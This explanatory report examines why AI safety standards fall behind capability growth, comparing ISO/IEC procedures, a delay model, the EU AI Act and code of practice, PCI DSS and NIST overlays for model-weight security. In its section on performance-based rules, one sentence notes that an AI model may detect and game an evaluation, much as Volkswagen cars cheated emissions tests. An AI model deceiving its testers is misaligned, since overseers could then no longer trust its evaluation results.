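# How safety standards keep up when AI capabilities change faster than the standards can be revised

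## Why do safety standards fall behind AI, and how can the delay be measured?

A safety standard is a published set of agreed requirements or guidelines for making a product, process or organisation safe. Engineers have relied on standards for more than a century, for products such as boilers, plugs and pacemakers, and committees have been writing them for artificial intelligence (AI) since the late 2010s. After a committee writes a standard, other people apply it for years. This works for boilers because they change slowly, but AI systems change within months, so a requirement that made sense to the committee can be out of date before the first company has applied it.

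Governments and standards bodies have tried several ways to help safety standards keep up with AI. Some word their requirements loosely enough that they rarely need changing. Others attach small add-on documents to a general framework, update a list every few weeks, approve future changes in advance, or pass laws that let an agency rewrite the technical parts. To compare these approaches, it helps to know where delays occur in the ordinary process and how long they last.

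### What a standard is, and what makes it binding

*A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the usual international definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The rulebook for international committees (ISO/IEC, 2026) defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve an objection, but they may go ahead if they fail.

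ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), both based in Geneva, publish that rulebook. Their members are national standards bodies, which send experts and vote, and the two organizations run a joint subcommittee on AI. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, does similar work for Europe. NIST, a government agency, publishes its own frameworks and catalogues after public comment, without a vote of national delegations. Regulators and AI companies also write their own guidance. Some companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards each one triggers.

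A standard binds nobody until a law cites it, a regulator requires it, a buyer writes it into a contract, or a court treats it as the measure of reasonable care. National bodies may republish an international standard as their own, and the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a special status, so a standard published in Geneva can end up in another country's regulations. Citation in law can also add to the delay, because when a law cites a dated edition, a newer edition doesn't change the legal requirement until lawmakers cite it too.

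### Where the years go

Standards bodies differ in their procedures, but AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* finds the same six broad stages in all of them, starting with a proposal. ISO and IEC add an optional preliminary stage before the proposal, for subjects that may still be too immature. The six stages are as follows.

| Stage | What happens | Time under the 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
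| Proposal | The committee's voting members decide whether to start; two-thirds of those voting must agree, and normally four or five must commit experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair so decides |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | No separate limit |
| Committee | Members comment on the draft, in as many rounds as agreement takes | 8 to 16 weeks a round |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote; two-thirds of the committee's voting members must approve, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative | 12 weeks |
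| Approval | The national bodies vote on a final text that nobody may now change | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | 6 weeks |

With one round of comments and the default periods, voting and commenting take 38 weeks, or nearly nine months, not counting drafting. Some projects can finish sooner, because a chair can drop the committee stage and a text that needs no technical changes after the enquiry vote goes straight to publication.

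The rules also close a standard to new evidence well before publication. Comments that arrive after the enquiry vote closes wait for the next review of the standard. After that vote, the secretariat has up to 16 weeks to prepare the final text, the central office has up to 12 weeks to circulate it, and the last vote and publication take 6 weeks each. For up to 40 weeks, an outsider who discovers a new hazard therefore has no formal way to have it considered before the standard is published.

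Until October 2026, ISO committees chose among three tracks, which ISO/IEC (2024) set at 18, 24 and 36 months from accepting a proposal to publishing the standard. On every track, the committee had to register its enquiry draft twelve months before the end. A faster track therefore shortened only the drafting, which got about six months on the fastest track and two years on the slowest. An ISO planning chart divides the final twelve months among document preparation, translation, the ballot, resolving comments and publication processing.

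ISO (2026) announced the end of the three tracks in a circular to its members. Since 5 October 2026, every project has had 36 months to reach the approval stage, with one possible extension of up to twelve months for an international standard. The central office cancels projects that miss the limit. The new timeline looks looser for slow projects, although the circular describes it as stricter. The old 36-month track allowed an extension of up to nine months, so projects had to be published within 45 months. Under the new rules, a project can reach approval at month 48 and still need five more months before publication. Under both sets of rules, the clock starts only once members have accepted the proposal.

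Actual projects have come close to these limits. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, records a meeting where Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, estimated that ISO/IEC's AI risk management standard took four to five years to develop. He thought that was far too long.

A published standard traditionally stands for five years before it is reviewed. CEN's *Review of European Standards* follows this interval but allows an earlier review on request. For standards that Europe takes over from ISO, CEN waits for ISO's decision. From 1 May 2027, ISO is replacing its systematic review with "stability dates", which mark the end of the period in which users can expect a document to stay the same. For a first edition, the date may be at most five years ahead, but each time the committee confirms the text,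 it may set a new date up to twelve years away. Committees may start a revision earlier whenever they think one is necessary, but they are not required to.

### The same months, measured in AI capability

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark gives a sense of how much AI capabilities can change while a standard is being developed. It tests reasoning in small interactive environments. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, humans could solve all the environments and the leading models scored under 1%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The eight months between these results were slightly shorter than ISO's default voting and commenting periods combined.

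*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests something closer to ordinary work. It gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two slightly older models. By then, a committee that had started work on agents in October 2025 on the 36-month track would still have had almost a year before its enquiry draft was due.

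Benchmark scores measure ability, which is only loosely related to danger. A rule about keeping logs does not become outdated when models get better at solving puzzles. Scores matter for requirements that depend, explicitly or implicitly, on what a system can do, such as which tasks need a human check, how long an agent may run unattended, and which systems count as exceptional.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

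Complaints that law falls behind technology predate modern AI. Gary Marchant, an American law professor, called this lag the "pacing problem" in the 2011 volume *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. He attributed it to much law being written as if technology were static, and to the institutions that could update that law (legislatures, agencies, courts) getting slower while technology sped up.

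Standards bodies now say themselves that standards are falling behind AI. When ASTM International (2026), an American standards organisation, announced a survey of AI standards, its vice president Mohsen Seifi said that AI "is advancing faster than the standards infrastructure" needed for safe deployment. The survey recommends a more agile approach. ITU identifies a less obvious gap, saying that AI safety research is also falling behind AI capabilities. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the meeting, called the science of controlling AI "mostly nonexistent". If this second gap is real, committees that work faster may only run out of well-founded material for their standards sooner.

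That is close to a worry that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody can yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are plain, the technology is embedded in the economy and changing it is slow and expensive. This dilemma is a reason to doubt that hurrying is enough to solve Marchant's problem, since an early standard may fix the wrong things in place. Collingridge advised keeping decisions easy to correct, which most mechanisms for updating standards are meant to do.

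### How old is the evidence?

Suppose a standard takes D years to draft, is based on evidence from the day drafting began, and is used for T years before the next edition replaces it. The evidence is D years old at publication and D + T years old when the standard is replaced, so its average age while the standard is in use is the midpoint, D + T/2. With D = 3 and T = 5, people are applying evidence that is between three and eight years old, and 5.5 years old on average.

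Five years is an optimistic value for T, however. Under ISO's rules, a decision to revise a standard opens a new project. If the committee waits the full five years to decide, the old text also stands for the three years of redrafting. The table shows this case and a few others. The one-year drafting time for a Publicly Available Specification (a quick ISO/IEC document type with a maximum life of six years) is an assumption, as are the figures for the quarterly list.

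| Case | D | T | Age of the evidence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New edition ready after five years | 3 | 5 | 3 to 8 years | 5.5 years |
| Revision starts after five years | 3 | 8 | 3 to 11 years | 7 years |
| Committee confirms once for twelve years, then revises | 3 | 20 | 3 to 23 years | 13 years |
| Publicly Available Specification, kept for its full life | 1 | 6 | 1 to 7 years | 4 years |
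| List with a new release every quarter | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3 to 6 months | 4.5 months |

Shortening the drafting time by a year cuts the average delay by a year, while shortening the standing time, T, by a year cuts it by six months. But T is usually longer than the drafting time and can be reduced by more. A specification that is drafted quickly but then left unrevised for six years loses much of the time it saved.

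The model somewhat overstates the delay, because committees learn things while they draft. If a committee took in new evidence until the enquiry vote closed, then used the full 40 weeks that the rules allow for the remaining steps, the average age for a five-year edition would fall from 5.5 years to about 3.3. Real projects presumably fall between those two figures. The model also leaves out how fast the subject changes. An average age of 5.5 years would hardly matter for boilers, but the best Remote Labor Index score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a fifth of that time.

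Still, it sorts the available mechanisms quite well. Some shorten D. A Technical Specification, which ISO and IEC offer for subjects still under development, skips the enquiry stage and needs one eight-week ballot. A Publicly Available Specification needs only a simple majority, where other documents need two-thirds. Profiles select and rank a general framework's outcomes for one sector or technology, and overlays adjust a catalogue of security safeguards for one kind of system, so only the differences have to be drafted. In a delegated update, a legislature lets another body change a law's technical details, so fewer people have to agree.

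Living documents, which their editors may change at any time or in small, frequent releases, shorten T. ISO and IEC committees can do something similar by requesting a maintenance agency for a document that needs frequent changes, or by running the standard as a database.

Other mechanisms try to avoid the need for revision. A state-of-the-art clause requires people to follow the best current established practice, even if that practice has changed since the clause took effect. A predetermined change control plan, used for medical devices, lists future changes that the maker may carry out without a new application. In these cases the text can age without the evidence becoming outdated, so D + T/2 no longer describes the delay. The delay depends instead on how quickly practice changes and who decides that it has changed.

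ISO's two fastest procedures belong to none of these groups. A correction removes errors and ambiguities, but the rules forbid using one to replace outdated information. A clarification comes within four weeks after the responsible group accepts a request, but it may not add or change requirements.

### Three ways for a requirement to lose its meaning

Age alone does not make a safety requirement ineffective. The rule that an operator must be able to stop a machine, for example, has lasted very well. Requirements can fail in different ways, and the remedy depends on how they fail.

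The simplest way for a standard to fall behind is for AI systems to overtake a threshold it sets. For example, a rule written in October 2025 might have required extra safeguards for any agent able to complete a tenth of the Remote Labor Index projects. No system came near that threshold at the time. By November 2026 the best system scored more than four times the threshold and two others more than twice, so a rule meant for exceptional systems would have been on its way to covering every leading product. Somebody would then have to change the threshold, which means revising the standard if the number is in its body.

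A requirement can also remain sensible within its scope while a new hazard emerges outside it. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards policy, described a similar situation in May 2026, as reported in GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026). The standards community had barely worked out how to evaluate predictive machine learning, such as systems that score loan applications or flag faults, when companies began to adopt agents that act on their own. He added that organisations still run many of the older systems, so a late standard for them is still useful, but it doesn't address the newer risk from agents.

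The last failure is that a company can meet a requirement on paper and be no safer for it, for instance by producing a risk assessment that no engineer ever reads. This has little to do with time, so faster revision does not help, and could make things worse if each new edition brings more paperwork. Nobody really knows how common such empty compliance is. Lane reports that there is no formal or shared method for measuring how standards development affects innovation and trust, and cites a NIST finding that none of the projects in ISO and IEC's AI subcommittee dealt with monitoring the societal effects of deployed systems. She proposes treating a standard like any other intervention, with a baseline, a comparison group and measured outcomes. Until someone does that, claims that a given AI standard reduced risk rest mostly on plausibility.

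### What slowness buys

There are reasons not to make D and T as small as possible. The need for consensus is a serious argument against minimising D. In its rulebook, ISO/IEC treats consensus as a necessary condition for standards that people will accept and widely use, and recognises that significant technical disagreements take time to discuss, negotiate and resolve. Most standards are voluntary, so a text that a third of the industry rejects may never affect anyone. Stability is also valuable. A manufacturer that has redesigned a product around a requirement wants to know that the requirement will still be there in two years, and stability dates exist to give users that assurance. Very frequent revision can also undermine legitimacy, because a small group that rewrites the rules every month will find it hard to honour the World Trade Organization's principles for international standards,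 which include transparency, openness and impartiality.

The argument covers only part of the delay, because translation and publication processing build no consensus. The rulebook itself warns national bodies against "dead time" and directs committees to cancel or convert a project if it would finish so late that the market adopts something else. A slow process also isn't necessarily fair. Lane notes that governments can use technical standards as trade barriers to protect a market. Time spent resolving real disagreement is probably justified, but the case for waiting five years before reviewing an AI standard is much weaker.

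### Five tests

Speed is therefore a poor measure on its own. Five tests together give a fairer comparison between mechanisms.

- Delay is the time between the appearance of new evidence, about a capability or a hazard, and the day on which organisations have to act on it. For ordinary standards D + T/2 is a rough estimate.
- Force is what happens to an organisation that ignores the requirement. A document with monthly updates that nobody has to follow does well on delay and badly here.
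- Checkability is whether an outsider can establish, from evidence, that an organisation complied. Two competent auditors should reach the same answer, and the answer should have some connection with actual risk.
- Accountability concerns the people who make the change: whether the public knows who they are, whether they have to give reasons, and whether those affected can object or appeal.
- Renegotiation is the amount of fresh agreement that each update takes. It runs from a full international vote to nothing at all.

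An ordinary ISO revision is slow, but it is a useful baseline for comparing ways to update standards. How binding the standard is depends entirely on who has cited it, and how easily compliance can be checked depends on how precisely the committee wrote it. The process has strong accountability because votes are recorded, every comment is answered and decisions can be appealed. It also requires the most renegotiation, because a revision reopens the text and the new edition must be voted on again. Most ways of reducing that renegotiation give discretion to an agency, an editor or the regulated company itself, so the gain in speed must be weighed against the effects on accountability and the ease of checking compliance.

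## Can requirements be worded so that they rarely need revising?

A committee can sometimes avoid revising a standard by stating an aim, a procedure or a moving benchmark and leaving the detail to the people who apply it. An auditor, regulator or court, rather than the committee, then has to judge whether that detail is good enough.

Protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, from theft is a useful example. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering. A thief who copies the weights gets the benefit of that spending and can also remove the safeguards. A rule against such theft can take at least four forms.

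| Wording | Example for model weights | What an auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed technique | Encrypt every link between sites with two devices from different suppliers | The devices, their certificates and the wiring |
| Performance level | Keep out ten professional hackers with €1 million and several months | Results of staged attacks of that strength |
| Management process | Decide which attackers to guard against, assess the risk, choose safeguards, review them yearly | Records, responsibilities, dates, and whether managers acted on the reviews |
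| State-of-the-art clause | Protect the weights in line with the state of the art | The company's safeguards against the best available on the day |

### Techniques and performance levels

The encryption rule comes from *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by a non-profit task force. It requires at least two encryptors in series on each link between sites, both validated to Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. Two competent auditors would almost certainly agree on whether a company had complied. But they might both pass a link that a foreign intelligence service can read, because the draft leaves open whether any long-distance connection can withstand such an attacker.

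The same draft includes a hardware cap on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If a model has size S and the cap is r, stealing the whole model takes time T = S/r. With an illustrative one-terabyte model and a cap of 10 kilobytes a second, the theft would take about three years. If engineers later shrank the model to a tenth of its size, it would take less than four months. A rule that fixed T instead of r would not need revising when this happened. Thiergart and colleagues let each organisation set the cap according to model size and the attackers it expects, so their technique already works partly like a performance level. It also assumes that models are much larger than the outputs they need to send, and the draft calls for other controls where that is false.

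Performance levels for weight security are usually defined by the attacker they should stop. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses a five-level scale from a 2024 framework. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 3 should stop crime syndicates or insiders. At level 5, a developer could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable institutions. A requirement worded this way becomes stricter as attackers improve, without anyone editing it. But compliance is hard to check at the top of the scale. Thiergart and colleagues compare a level 5 operation to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion, which no auditor could stage. An attack by the table's ten hackers would be more realistic to stage. That number comes from the definition of an outside, non-state attacker in the European Commission's *Code of Practice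 for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

Counting thefts of model weights would not work either, because careless developers would have passed along with careful ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although some developers had made no public commitments on security.

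Companies may optimise for whatever a regulator measures. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2003) distinguish between prescribing actions and requiring results, and requiring results is often presented as the flexible, modern choice. A 2017 article by Coglianese and Nash, summarised in Nimonik's *The Mirage of Performance Based Regulations*, examines how that approach failed for diesel engines. Volkswagen's cars detected the official emissions test and ran cleanly only during it. Makers of heavy truck engines had been caught in a similar scandal in the 1990s. An AI model may game a test without its maker intending it, so the EU code requires evaluation methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers.

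### Requiring a process

If regulators can neither name the right technique nor measure the result, they can require companies to manage the risk. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) compared this approach with requiring a technique or a result, using a theoretical framework and case studies on food safety, industrial safety and pollution. They concluded that it does relatively well when firms differ too much for one technique to suit them all and when results are hard to measure, and both conditions hold for the security of model weights.

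There is less evidence that such rules work than their popularity suggests. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) found relatively few empirical studies. The best-known study is Bennear's *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007). In the 1990s, 14 US states had adopted such rules for toxic chemicals, requiring each plant to review its production and write its own goals and procedures for reducing risk. Bennear followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without the rules, comparing their toxic releases, their efforts to prevent pollution and the number of chemicals they reported. The study found that the rules measurably improved the plants' environmental performance.

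This is evidence that a planning requirement can change what companies do, not only what they write down. But the evidence depended on a federal inventory to which plants in every state reported their releases, whether or not their state had the rule. The plants supplied their own figures, which weakens the evidence. No comparable record exists for attempts to steal model weights. The EU code could start one, since it requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including theft of its weights, within five days.

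Voluntary programmes have a weaker record. Coglianese and Nash also studied Performance Track, a US Environmental Protection Agency scheme whose members promised to exceed legal standards in return for publicity and fewer inspections. According to a review in Jotwell, they combined the agency's data with interviews and a survey of facilities inside and outside the scheme. They found that members stood out more for their interest in outside recognition than for better environmental results.

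That finding matters for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, because certification is usually voluntary. Published in December 2023, the standard requires an AI policy, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and reviews by top management. An annex lists 38 controls, and a company can leave one out if it records why. Few of the controls name a technique. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.8* quotes a typical title, "Objectives for responsible development of AI system". The standard should therefore go out of date slowly, since a company that replaces chatbots with agents has to revise its risk assessment but does so under the same requirement.

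An auditor certifying how a company protects its model weights would look for a risk assessment that covers theft, a chosen set of safeguards and evidence that staff use them, but would not normally test the safeguards by trying to steal the weights. A certificate shows that an outside body sampled the evidence and found a working management system within a stated scope, which may cover only one product or department. It doesn't show that a particular model is safe, or that two certified companies tolerate the same amount of risk. The EU decided not to rely on ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act.

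### The state of the art in EU law

EU lawmakers often tie requirements to the state of the art, which can advance without a change to the law. Providers of high-risk systems must meet the AI Act's requirements taking into account the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art on AI and AI-related technologies" (European Commission, *Article 8*). Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the July 2026 consolidated text, which has the same wording. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, similarly requires organisations to secure personal data with appropriate measures, "taking into account the state of the art", the cost, the nature and purposes of the processing, and the risk to people. It mentions encryption as an example but names no algorithm, so a cipher can become unacceptable without a new law.

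Only the GDPR article mentions cost. Both articles use the phrase "taking into account", which is weaker than a duty to match the best available protection.

The phrase "state of the art" can also mean different things. The EU code's glossary, as given in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines it as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, therefore reads the code as requiring developers to exceed best practice. But Article 8 refers to the *generally acknowledged* state of the art, and a method at the forefront of research is, almost by definition, not yet generally acknowledged. A new kind of chip that keeps a model's weights encrypted during use might count as state of the art under the code but not under Article 8.

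In its 1978 decision on the Kalkar nuclear reactor, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court compared ways of wording technical requirements. If a law refers to generally recognised rules of technology, a judge only has to find out what most practitioners accept, but the law lags behind the technology. Referring to the state of the art keeps the law current, but officials and judges then have to take part in the experts' disputes.

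In practice the company first decides whether its measures are adequate, a regulator may disagree, and a court makes the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice set out how this works under the GDPR in December 2023, after hackers had published data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. National courts must assess the actual security measures in light of the risks. A successful attack alone does not prove that the measures were inadequate, but the organisation that held the data has to prove they were appropriate. An expert report is not always needed to prove this, and it may not be enough. The burden of proof matters because an outsider would otherwise have to show what a company should have done without seeing its systems.

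Companies can reduce the uncertainty by following a harmonised standard. The European Commission expects these standards to supply the detailed specifications behind the AI Act's high-risk requirements, and a provider that follows one is presumed to conform. But once a standard exists, many providers will probably treat it as the state of the art until the next edition, which brings back the problem the clause was meant to avoid. The EU code gives less protection, since its first objective states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Developers that rely on a state-of-the-art method must also keep a justification for choosing it, which the EU's AI Office can request.

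### A listed technique with a tested alternative

PCI DSS, the data security standard for organisations that handle payment card data, combines fixed techniques with durable objectives. Since version 4.0, firms have been able to meet most requirements either as written or through the "customized approach". The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach* explains that a firm using this approach meets the requirement's stated objective instead of its literal text, and that this works best for firms with strong risk management.

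The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Roles and Responsibilities for the Customized Approach* lists what a firm must do in return for this freedom. The firm must document each control, explain how it meets the objective, show through a risk analysis that it protects at least as well as the written requirement, test it, and describe how the firm will keep monitoring it. According to WithPCI, an unofficial copy of the standard, senior management must also approve the evidence, and the firm must repeat the risk analysis at least every twelve months.

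The assessor's job changes even more. Under the ordinary approach, the standard supplies the tests. Customized controls all differ, so the assessor has to devise, document and carry out tests for them, according to WithPCI. For the same reason, firms that assess themselves can't use this option, according to Schellman's *Preparing for the PCI DSS Customized Approach*. Some rules also stay fixed. McDermott Will & Emery's *PCI DSS 4.0 Introduces Transformational Change* cites the ban on storing sensitive authentication data after a payment is authorised. Such a flat prohibition leaves little to customize and rarely goes out of date.

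The EU code treats model weights in nearly the same way. Its security appendix pairs each objective with a technique. To prevent unauthorised access to stored weights, for example, developers encrypt them with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys on a dedicated chip. A developer may use another method that achieves the objective if it justifies the choice in its report to the AI Office, so a listed technique can become outdated without forcing a revision. For weights in use, the appendix lists trusted execution environments, protected areas within a processor. A year later, *AI Security Priorities* proposed new hardware for highly sensitive settings where that protection is insufficient, and a developer could adopt such hardware without any change to the code.

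The code is weaker than PCI on independent checks of alternative measures. A PCI assessor must test every customized control, while a developer under the code explains its alternative to the AI Office. The code's objective of independent validation applies only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and a large AI company will seldom conclude that about its own security team.

### Principles or rules for the most capable AI?

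Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, give the fullest argument about how specific requirements for AI should be. They distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from principles, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". In their view, rules suit cases where people understand the risk, know which behaviour reduces it and badly need legal certainty. Where a company's interests diverge from the public's, they favour either rules or close supervision. They also consider who should fill in the detail, which depends on who has the expertise, who can update the text quickly and whether anyone can oversee them.

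Schuett and colleagues apply this to nine safety practices. Requirements to report information about models can already be quite specific, because governments know roughly what to ask for. Requirements to test models for dangerous capabilities should stay abstract, because testing is still "more art than science". Requirements to secure model weights fall in between, because good protection depends on the details of each system, but regulators can draw on the relevant knowledge of national security experts. They recommend starting mostly with principles under close oversight, urgently building up regulators' expertise, and moving towards rules as good practice emerges. They also warn against too much detail in voluntary standards.

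They also list seven assumptions and accept that more rules might be better if any assumption is wrong, which makes the argument unusually easy to test. Their judgement on model weights has held up well. Less than two years later, Thiergart and colleagues had drafted detailed controls with help from government security specialists and AI companies' security engineers, though they left several large questions open.

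Another assumption is that frontier developers are few and rich enough to tolerate legal uncertainty. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter also assumed that it would cover 5 to 15 providers. But in a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the chapter, they warned that the AI Act's computing threshold might capture hundreds of models within a few years. Judging each case on its merits is feasible with a dozen companies, but it would be much harder with a hundred.

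Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that misaligned incentives could be an argument for either rules or principles, because companies can exploit loopholes in rules and interpret principles to suit themselves. The argument for principles therefore depends largely on the assumption that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. That is plausible, since finding a flaw in a plan is usually easier than devising the plan, but regulators need the time and knowledge to make the assessment. After New Zealand adopted a performance-based building code in the early 1990s, thousands of new homes let in water. Peter May, a political scientist whose study of the episode Schuett and colleagues cite, attributed the failure to weak accountability in the system that applied the code.

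The AI Office was short of such people when the code appeared in July 2025. The chairs praised its staff but wanted its AI safety unit expanded to 100 people, and noted that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. A regulator in that position will struggle to tell a sound alternative safeguard from an inadequate one. For model weights, it would probably do better to require a short list of fixed techniques, such as encryption, a register of every copy and a cap on outgoing data, and accept that the list will need revising.

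## How do profiles and overlays adapt a framework without rewriting it?

A list of required techniques is easier to revise when it is in a separate document from the general framework. NIST organises much of its cybersecurity guidance this way, with a few broad texts that it revises every several years, and profiles and overlays that adapt them to one industry or kind of technology. NIST began its first AI profile in late 2023 and its AI overlays in 2025, so there is now some record of how long these take to develop and how much they require.

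### The Cybersecurity Framework and its profiles

A presidential order of February 2013 required NIST to produce a voluntary framework for protecting critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, against cyberattack. NIST published the first edition a year later and a modest revision, version 1.1, in April 2018. Version 2.0 (NIST, 2024), released in February 2024, is for organisations of any size or sector. The first edition was current for just over four years and the second for almost six.

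The framework is built around a list of outcomes, which NIST calls the core. Its top level has six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. NIST added Govern in 2024, partly by regrouping older material. The functions divide into 22 categories, and those into 106 subcategories, which are the outcomes. For instance, Protect has a category for data security, and its first subcategory is that "the confidentiality, integrity, and availability of data-at-rest are protected". For an AI developer, that would cover stored model weights. The core does not name encryption or any other technique.

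The 2014 edition included almost the same outcome in fewer words. The outcome has lasted because it leaves out everything that was likely to change, but that also means it gives an auditor little to check.

An organisation applies the core by building an organisational profile. It decides which systems the profile covers, gathers its policies and risk assessments, and lists the outcomes it achieves now and those it wants to achieve. It then plans work to close the gap between the two lists. A clinic might put recovering patient records near the top of its plan, while a chip designer might start with stored data, and each can set its priorities without anyone else's agreement.

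A community profile does part of that work once for many organisations with similar concerns. According to NIST, manufacturing, finance and telecommunications already have one. The draft guide *NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0: A Guide to Creating Community Profiles* (Pascoe, Snyder and Scarfone, 2024) offers a template and describes a life cycle of four stages: plan, develop, use and maintain. A community profile ranks the framework's outcomes and adds advice without changing their wording. Banks and factories can therefore set different priorities without delaying a new edition of the framework.

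### The control catalogue and its small releases

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually known as SP 800-53, is a catalogue of safeguards that organisations can choose from. It lists about a thousand controls and control enhancements. Controls are specific safeguards, such as logging or access limits, and enhancements strengthen them. US federal agencies must choose their safeguards from the catalogue, and many companies use it by choice or under contract.

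Each system needs only some of the controls in the catalogue. An agency first rates the harm that a security failure would cause as low, moderate or high. A companion volume, SP 800-53B, gives a baseline, or starting set of controls, for each rating. The agency then tailors the baseline by dropping controls that do not apply, adding others and filling in the many details that NIST leaves blank on purpose, such as how often to scan for weaknesses. NIST calls these blanks organisation-defined parameters.

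An overlay is a set of controls already tailored to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that developers of an overlay can select controls from the catalogue, change their wording, add guidance and fill in values the controls leave blank. They can start from a baseline or build the set without one.

NIST published the catalogue's fourth revision in April 2013 and its fifth in September 2020, more than seven years later. It then began to issue small numbered releases between full revisions. Release 5.2.0 is the clearest test of this method. In June 2025, Executive Order 14306 required NIST to add guidance on deploying software patches safely by 2 September. NIST's *Draft SP 800-53 Controls on Secure and Reliable Patches Available for Comment* (2025) set a two-week public comment period ending on 5 August. According to NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls*, the agency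 released a preview on 22 August and the final text on 27 August, less than twelve weeks after the order.

The release added three controls or enhancements, revised one and changed the explanatory text of six others. One of the additions concerns finding the root cause of a failed update. NIST also updated the matching assessment procedures, so auditors had tests for the new controls from the first day, and published everything in formats that software can read (NIST, 2025). Victoria Pillitteri, who works on the catalogue, described the approach as an effort to issue standards "at the pace of technology" (NIST, 2025).

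At least one large user adopted the release quickly. The Texas A&M System's *Updated Security Control Standards Catalog, September 2025* (2025) incorporated it on 3 September, a week after NIST finished it. The university system generates its catalogue with code, which probably helped. This example shows how quickly new text can reach an organisation's rulebook, but not whether anyone on a campus changed how they patch software.

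NIST also avoided the hardest negotiation in Release 5.2.0 by leaving the baselines unchanged. An agency already using the moderate baseline got no new mandatory controls. The additions take effect only where an agency, a customer or an overlay selects them, so the release came out with little delay but had little binding effect on its own.

### From a general control to one for AI

NIST's most concrete plans for AI overlays are in an annotated outline issued for a workshop in January 2026 (NIST, 2026). The outline covers predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast from past data. Its two cases are predicting when machines will need repair and screening job applicants' résumés. It contains eleven sample controls, including RA-05, which concerns scanning for vulnerabilities. The overlay changes the catalogue's version of RA-05 as follows.

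| Layer | What it contributes to RA-05 |
|---|---|
| Catalogue | Scan systems and applications at a frequency the organisation chooses, and when relevant new vulnerabilities come to light |
| Moderate baseline | Includes the control but leaves the frequency blank |
| AI overlay: value for the blank | At deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals the organisation sets from its risk assessment |
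| AI overlay: explanation | Consider machine learning frameworks, specialised libraries that change often, computing resources and model files |
| AI overlay: reference | Two entries in NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning |

Suppose a factory scans its systems monthly and retrains its repair model weekly. If each retraining counts as a significant change, the factory needs 52 scans a year instead of 12. Otherwise, the monthly schedule may still comply. The outline does not define "significant", and the value that fills the blank includes another interval for the organisation to choose. Two auditors would agree on whether the factory scanned at deployment, but they could easily disagree about whether each retraining requires a scan.

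An ordinary scanner checks for known software flaws, so it may not detect a model that an attacker has corrupted through its training data. NIST asks organisations to consider how to adapt their existing tools but does not say which tools would detect such corruption.

Of the eleven samples, NIST tailors RA-05 the most. It only adds explanatory text to the other ten, and it doesn't change the requirement's wording in any of the eleven. Under SP 800-53, organisations use explanatory text as they need it, so these additions create no new duties by themselves.

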